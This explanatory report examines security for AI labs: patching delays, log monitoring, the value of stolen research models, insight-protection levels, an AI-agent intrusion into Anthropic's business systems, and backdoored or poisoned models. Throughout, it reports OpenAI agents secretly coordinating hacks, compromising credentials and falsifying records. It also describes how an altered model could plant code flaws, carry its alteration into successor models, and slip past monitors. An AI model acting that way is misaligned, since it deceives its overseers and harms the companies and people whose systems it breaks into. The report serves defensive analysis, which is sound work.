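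A simple model shows when automated bug-finding favours attackers and when it favours defenders. Suppose a system has 100 unknown flaws. The company and an attacker search it independently with equally good tools, which find any given flaw with probability *q*. The company fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use the flaws that it found and the company missed, on average 100 × *q* × (1 − *q*). If the company hasn't yet installed 30 percent of its fixes, the attacker can also use some flaws that the company already knows about.

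| Chance that a search finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the company installs every fix | Usable flaws if 30 percent of fixes are waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 33 |
| 90% | 9 | 33 |
| 99% | 1 | 30 |

Better tools help the attacker at first and the defender later, but the defender's gain almost disappears if fixes are slow. The model may overstate the attacker's success because it leaves out the possibility that both sides use similar AI models and find the same flaws, in which case the attacker would mostly find ones the company has already fixed. It also leaves out the new flaws that agents introduce as they keep adding code, which help the attacker.

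Anthropic estimated that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which suggests a rough value for *q*. If *q* is one-third, the attacker would have about 22 usable flaws, close to the worst case. The actual value may be higher, because those bugs had already got past the company's earlier checks and were presumably harder to find than most, and because models have improved since.

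AISI says that defenders have made significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a security audit had found several serious issues and that the company had fixed them. The audit and fixes took a great deal of human work, though. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks*, many OpenAI teams put other work on hold and the company deliberately slowed its research. That may be a one-time effort to catch up, but so far AI hasn't made good security easy, even for a company with some of the best models. The Indian Express reports that in late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data accessed included business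 contacts and basic account records.

Safer programming languages such as Rust prevent a whole class of flaws, because ordinary code written in them can't read or overwrite memory it has no right to. Such errors are common in older languages such as C, and the forum flaw that Hacktron found was one of them. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 to 24 percent of security flaws in Android over six years, mainly because its engineers wrote new code in safer languages. This is good evidence for the languages, but Google didn't rewrite most of its old code. An automated rewrite would have to reproduce everything the old program did, and few people would be able to check it. To protect weights, a company could start by rewriting the small amount of code that runs beside them.

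Finer permissions would have limited the damage in the Hacktron case. A sign-in token for a discussion forum also worked for ChatGPT, and ChatGPT could open the company's code. OpenAI has since narrowed those tokens, which didn't require AI. In Shlegeris's version, an AI grants access for one task and withdraws it afterwards. Such a system could keep up with thousands of agents, but an attacker would try to persuade it that a request was legitimate. For access to weights, a company would still want two people to approve.

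### Reading every log

Constant log review has the best record so far. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion through its own AI-assisted detection, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that Hugging Face staff later counted about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents over roughly two and a half days. That is about five a minute, so someone who read the logs once a day would have been about 7,000 actions behind.

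Most companies seem much worse at noticing attacks. During Hacktron's wider project, its researchers repeatedly crashed companies' servers by sending them thousands of files, and they know of only one company, Shopify, that noticed. The crashes would have left traces in logs, so a program that read all the logs might have alerted the others.

Monitoring every agent action produces false alarms that someone has to sort. Suppose 30,000 agents each take 100 actions a day, and a monitoring model wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000. Security staff would get 300 false alarms a day. A second model can sort them, but it may dismiss an attacker's actions as another false alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a case in which the difficulty came after detection. A monitor protects weights only if an alarm about activity near them stops the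 job automatically, before anyone has worked out what the alarm means.

### The wait between finding a flaw and fixing it

In both of the summer's intrusions at OpenAI, attackers benefited from old problems. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents found a recently disclosed flaw in a Linux machine beneath their test environment, according to Axios. Hacktron says that the operating system under the forum software had not received a security-relevant fix. Such a fix has to pass through several organisations. A component's maintainers correct it, the operating system's maintainers adapt the correction to older versions, the software supplier rebuilds its product, and the customer installs it. Finding flaws faster doesn't speed up any of these steps.

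A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so delays in installing fixes become more dangerous as attackers get faster. Suppose a company installs fixes after 14 days. Attackers who need 30 days to build an attack from a published fix would be too late, but an AI agent that needs one day would leave the company exposed for 13 days. If a new flaw of this kind appeared every two weeks, the company would be exposed almost all the time.

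While a company waits for a fix to a flaw, it can block the dangerous behaviour with a temporary shield. The Hacker News describes a tool called Shirudo that lets defenders test whether a shield stops an attack without blocking legitimate requests. Shields suit publicly accessible services, where many attackers can reach a flaw within hours of its disclosure.

The 24-hour wait at SL4 slows repairs to systems near the weights, and so does screening every update for an isolated network. Holding back new packages for a few weeks would also delay urgent fixes. A company could let security fixes through faster, but an attacker would then disguise a malicious change as a security fix, much as an agent in AISI's July test disguised one as a bug fix. It is probably safer to keep the delay for code beside the weights and shut off the affected systems until the repair has passed review. Few people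 can reach those systems, and a research cluster can stop for a day more easily than a service with paying customers.

A company can attack its own systems to find out how long it has before outsiders could break in. It can't learn this from RAND's headcounts. When a rival releases a stronger model, the company's security team could give that model the same starting points an outsider would have and record how far it gets, as AISI does with its simulated network. The tokens would cost a few thousand dollars at Hacktron's prices. The team would have to start on the day of the release, since Hacktron's attack worked one day after Opus 5 came out.

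## What there is to steal or alter when the model does the research

RAND's 2024 scale measures how well a company prevents others from copying its model weights. That focus was reasonable when models mostly answered questions. When a model also does research, its weights are worth more to a thief, and the know-how its research produces becomes easier to find. An attacker may also gain more by secretly changing the model than by stealing it.

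### What a stolen research model is worth

Someone who steals a model that answers questions gets roughly what paying customers already have, without the filters or fees. A model that does research is more like a team of staff. Its owner may not sell access to it at all, and a thief can use it to develop a better model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between what a thief gains from weights and from algorithmic insights. Stolen weights are useful immediately, because the thief can run them without doing any research. Stolen insights can help the thief build several generations of models, but only if the thief has enough chips, data and engineers. The distinction is less clear when the stolen weights are for a model that can do research, because the thief can use the model for some of the engineers' work.

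They don't supply the chips. A simple formula of the kind economists use for production shows how much this matters:

speed of research = *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*)

*L* is the amount of research labour, human and AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. *a*, between 0 and 1, is how much labour matters compared with computing power. Suppose the stolen model gives a thief ten times as much labour. The last column compares a thief with the owner, assuming the thief has the same labour but a tenth of the chips.

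| Value of *a* | Thief's speed-up from ten times the labour | Thief's speed compared with the owner's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 20% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 50% |

The right value of *a* is uncertain. The table also overstates the thief's gain, because agents need chips, and a thief with few chips could not run as many as the owner. A state with large data centres would gain far more from the theft than a criminal group, which would probably do better to sell the file.

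The thief also lacks the software around the model, such as the tools, confined environments and standing instructions that let thousands of agents work at once. Public agent software could replace some of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such software among algorithmic insights and describe these techniques as relatively cheap to implement. Lacking it would therefore probably delay a competent thief by months at most.

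Stolen weights also lose value as newer models appear. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, anyone who knew the newer methods could match a $200 million model two years later for $25 million. Slow thefts are therefore less worthwhile. In the earlier example, a thief limited to 1 percent of the outbound cap needed 386 days to copy two terabytes. By then, a rival could train an equally good model with about a third of the original computing power.

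A thief who gets a research model quickly can avoid much of this loss by using it to develop its successor. Outbound data limits therefore matter more for research models than file size alone would indicate, because delaying the theft by even a few months can remove most of the thief's advantage.

### Whether any company can keep it from a state

Some AI safety researchers argue that a company whose AI makes research ten times faster would need SL5, and something stronger soon afterwards. In six months, the company would make five years of progress at the old pace, and a rival still working at that pace would be four and a half years behind. A state that far behind would have an unusually strong reason to steal the model, and might put more effort into it than into any earlier theft.

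These researchers want a cyberattack to have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years, even if it is one of a state's three highest-priority attacks of the year. If the risk is the same in both years, this allows a 5 to 11 percent chance of theft each year.

A critic with experience in formal security work replied that no organisation can be made fully secure against a state. He did not think any set of measures, short of never creating the file, could give a file in daily use 80 percent protection against such an attacker for two years. He also expected companies to reject strict isolation, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent.

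RAND defines SL5 modestly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The critic may also be right about substitutes, since OpenAI's offline training runs fall well short of an isolated research network.

His argument is weaker as a reason to give up on better security, because protection can be useful without lasting for two years. Suppose a state has a 50 percent chance per year of stealing a company's current model. If the company replaces its model every six months, each model has about a 29 percent chance of being stolen while it is the newest, and the state can try again with the next one. That is bad, but much better than certain theft in the first week.

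### Ideas small enough to overhear

A state that cannot get the weights can try to learn how the company made them. RAND's report on this problem, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on 20 July 2026, uses the same method as the 2024 report on weights. The researchers held a workshop with 20 experts in San Francisco in May 2025, interviewed eight experts and searched the literature. Half of the workshop participants took part remotely and in their own time. The experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker and how well defences would work. The researchers compared these ratings to find where a security level was too weak or too strict.

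They arrived at 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. Of these, 38 come from the 2024 list and six are new:

- former employees
- conversations designed to draw out secrets without the speaker noticing
- watching or listening from outside a building
- devices hidden inside a building
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks insights

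Several of the new vectors would be almost useless for stealing weights. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device that went undiscovered until 1952. A device like that could easily have picked up an explanation of a training method, though not a terabyte of numbers.

An idea is easier to steal if it is short, if many employees need it, if it exists in several places and if outsiders can infer it from the product. Weights can be kept on a few servers, but a training method may be in the code, a design document, a slide and the heads of everyone who worked on it. The most valuable ideas are not always the hardest to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of attention, the mechanism behind the transformer design that most language models use. They point out that someone could explain it at a party.

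Suppose a researcher can explain an insight in a 30-minute phone call. At 150 words a minute and six bytes a word, a transcript would be 27 kilobytes. A thief using 1 percent of a 6-megabyte-per-second limit on outbound data could send it in about half a second.

The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and of the weight security level with the same number. The table leaves out the staff rules described earlier, such as vetting and mandatory holidays.

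| Level | How the company divides its knowledge | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Private test copies of AI models, intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | Only teams that need sensitive research see it | Encrypted devices, control over which insights enter training data |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of members | Labelled documents, no personal devices or removable storage |
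| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Isolated networks, copies that expire, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in two of the top compartments | Approved locations only, separate suppliers for each compartment |

The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels. For the higher levels, some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states.

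A company may protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects weights at SL4 and insights at ISL2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. This makes sense against a thief with few chips. But a state with many chips could use the insights to train its own model, and the company's heavy spending on protecting the weights would not prevent that.

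The report offers little evidence on automated research. Only one of the 20 workshop participants was an expert in AI research, and the workshop took place more than a year before Anthropic reported that Claude was leading a quarter of its research. The participants worried about coding assistants revealing one project's secrets to another, but said much less about the records that agents create.

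### Research that leaves a written record

Human researchers usually write down the method that worked and keep the failed attempts, and the reasons for trying them, in memory. An agent has to work from text, so it leaves a fuller record. Its transcript can contain the question, the plan, the code, the results and its reasoning about what to try next.

Records of failed experiments are valuable too. If one idea in a hundred works, a rival with the logs can run the successful experiment and skip the other 99. The rival would still need to adapt the idea to its own systems, but would save most of the computing power spent on the search.

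Standing instructions for AI agents are another new source of secrets. In them, staff write down things a new colleague would once have learned by asking, such as which training settings to avoid, how to restart a failed run and where results go. An intruder who reads these files learns how the company works and perhaps where it stores checkpoints.

The volume of transcripts does little to protect them. On the earlier assumptions, 30,000 agents could write about 520 gigabytes a day, enough to exceed the size of a two-terabyte model in four days. Copying everything through a tight cap on outbound data would be slow, but an intruder who controls an agent inside the network can have it search the transcripts and send out a few pages of findings.

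Having more of the know-how in files and less in people's heads also helps the company, which can encrypt the files, log who reads them and divide them by project. RAND's experts considered human leaks the greatest threat to insights, and agents do not change jobs or discuss their work at conferences. Outsiders can still use prompt injection to get information from an agent, but the company can at least record the exchange.

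Deleting transcripts quickly would reduce what a thief could find, but investigators need them. At OpenAI, the first note between agents dates from 12 May 2026, and the company traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July. A 30-day deletion rule would have erased the early evidence by then. A better compromise would be to keep transcripts inside the weight enclave, separated by project, and give investigators temporary access to the ones they need.

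Some companies may want to train new models on these transcripts, since they are examples of successful research. The weights would then contain some of the insights, so a thief who stole the weights could get those insights too.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's Slack

Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic in October 2026 showed how an attacker could get at a company's discussions without reaching its models. The start-up was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days and failed, then used AI agents, which found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

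Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. According to the Russian business site Inc. Russia, Anthropic also took the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

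Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious this was. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. Each has an interest in its own version, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He called them significant and said Anthropic could have done much better.

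Anthropic's statement that nobody reached the weights is plausible and reassuring, but it's still unclear how much the intruders could have learned. What the Slack messages revealed is not public. Anthropic built its index of automated research partly from records such as Slack messages, so those messages must describe a good deal of its research. A reader could search them for clues about what Anthropic was trying and what had worked.

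The Indian Express reports that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and has since restricted access to sensitive work. After a hacker took details about GPT-4 from Slack, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared an internal memo with some board members. The memo, which he wrote in 2023 and titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warned that China could infiltrate the company.

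An Infobae article describes each AI laboratory as two companies. One builds models under tight security, while the other pays salaries, sells licences and chats using the same tools as an ordinary business. RAND's security levels for model weights mostly cover the first. To protect its research insights, a company would have to move research discussions into the tightly secured part, or at least stop sales and payroll software from providing a path to them.

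### Altering the model instead of copying it

Both RAND reports are mainly about keeping secrets, and neither covers tampering in depth. *Why securing AI model weights isn't enough*, an essay in The Substrate, argues that altering a model that writes most of a company's code may benefit an attacker more than copying it.

A stolen copy of a model becomes outdated, and the thief needs chips to run it, whereas an altered model stays in place and runs on the victim's chips. If the altered model writes code, it can leave flaws that let the attacker in later. If it helps train the next model, it may be able to pass the alteration on, so replacing the altered model would not necessarily end the attack.

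Suppose a company merges 10,000 AI-written changes a month and an altered model hides a flaw in one of every thousand. If reviewers catch nine of the ten flaws, one a month still gets through. After a year there would be 12, and the attacker would know what to look for. A careful attacker might have the model add flaws only to code that controls access to the weights. These flaws would be rarer and more useful, because the attacker could use them to steal the weights.

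An attacker could change a model's behaviour without touching the weight file, by altering the training data, the program that scores the model's answers or the model's standing instructions. These changes can be small, and they enter the company's systems rather than leave them, so a limit on outbound data does not stop them.

Tampering has disadvantages for an attacker too. The change has to survive further training and testing, and its effects are less certain than those of owning a copy. If the company discovers the change, it can return to an earlier checkpoint, whereas it can never recover a stolen copy. It would then have to check all the code the altered model had written, which could be most of its recent code. A criminal who wants something to sell would probably still prefer a copy, while a state that wants lasting access might prefer to alter the model.

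### Which protections work against both

Protection against theft mainly limits who can read the weights, while protection against tampering limits who can change the weights or anything that affects them. Some measures do both.

| Protection | Against copying | Against altering |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound data limit | Slows it down | No effect |
| Read-only access | Little effect | Prevents direct changes to the weights |
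| Weight enclave with signed code | Strong | Blocks unapproved programs, but not harmful training data |
| Two approvals for each change | Strong if approvers act independently | Strong only if approvers also understand the change |
| Rerunning responses on a trusted copy | Limits smuggling | Detects a swapped model, unless the trusted copy is altered too |
| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Helps | Helps |

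A company could record which data, code and earlier checkpoint went into every model, and store a cryptographic fingerprint of each. If someone later replaced a file, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored one. Fingerprints can't show that the original data was harmless, so someone still has to check it. The company should not leave this to the model that will learn from the data or to a closely related model.

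Repeating part of a training run on separate machines could expose secret changes to the training program. If a run has 100 checkpoints, redoing the work between two consecutive ones takes about 1 percent of the run's compute. Redoing five randomly chosen stretches would have a 5 percent chance of catching an attacker who interfered in only one stretch. This method would not catch poisoned data, because the repeat would use the same data.

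Testing the finished model can miss tampering, because an altered model can behave normally until it meets a particular trigger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" research, in which a model inserted security flaws into the code it wrote when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and testers who never tried 2024 would not have seen it.

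### Whether anyone has done it

The public evidence comes mostly from experiments. Besides the Anthropic study, RAND's report cites 2021 research in which files planted in the training data made a code-completion model suggest weak encryption in chosen situations, without reducing its overall accuracy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are worried about poisoning that makes a model leak insights, but they give only a research example of it. They also say that real attacks specific to AI are still scarce and warn against taking comfort from this.

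Faulty training material can pass a company's checks by accident. In April, Anthropic found flaws in its reinforcement learning environments. As far as is known, nobody had planted them, but an attacker's changes might have passed the same checks. If a company trained its next model on transcripts like those from OpenAI's July incident, some of the training data would be records that agents had falsified.

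The lack of known cases of tampering is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened than a lack of known thefts would be. A thief has to move a very large file, which can set off an alarm, and may later use or sell the model where others notice it. Someone who has altered a model wants it to keep working as usual, and a flaw they planted in its code would look like any other bug.
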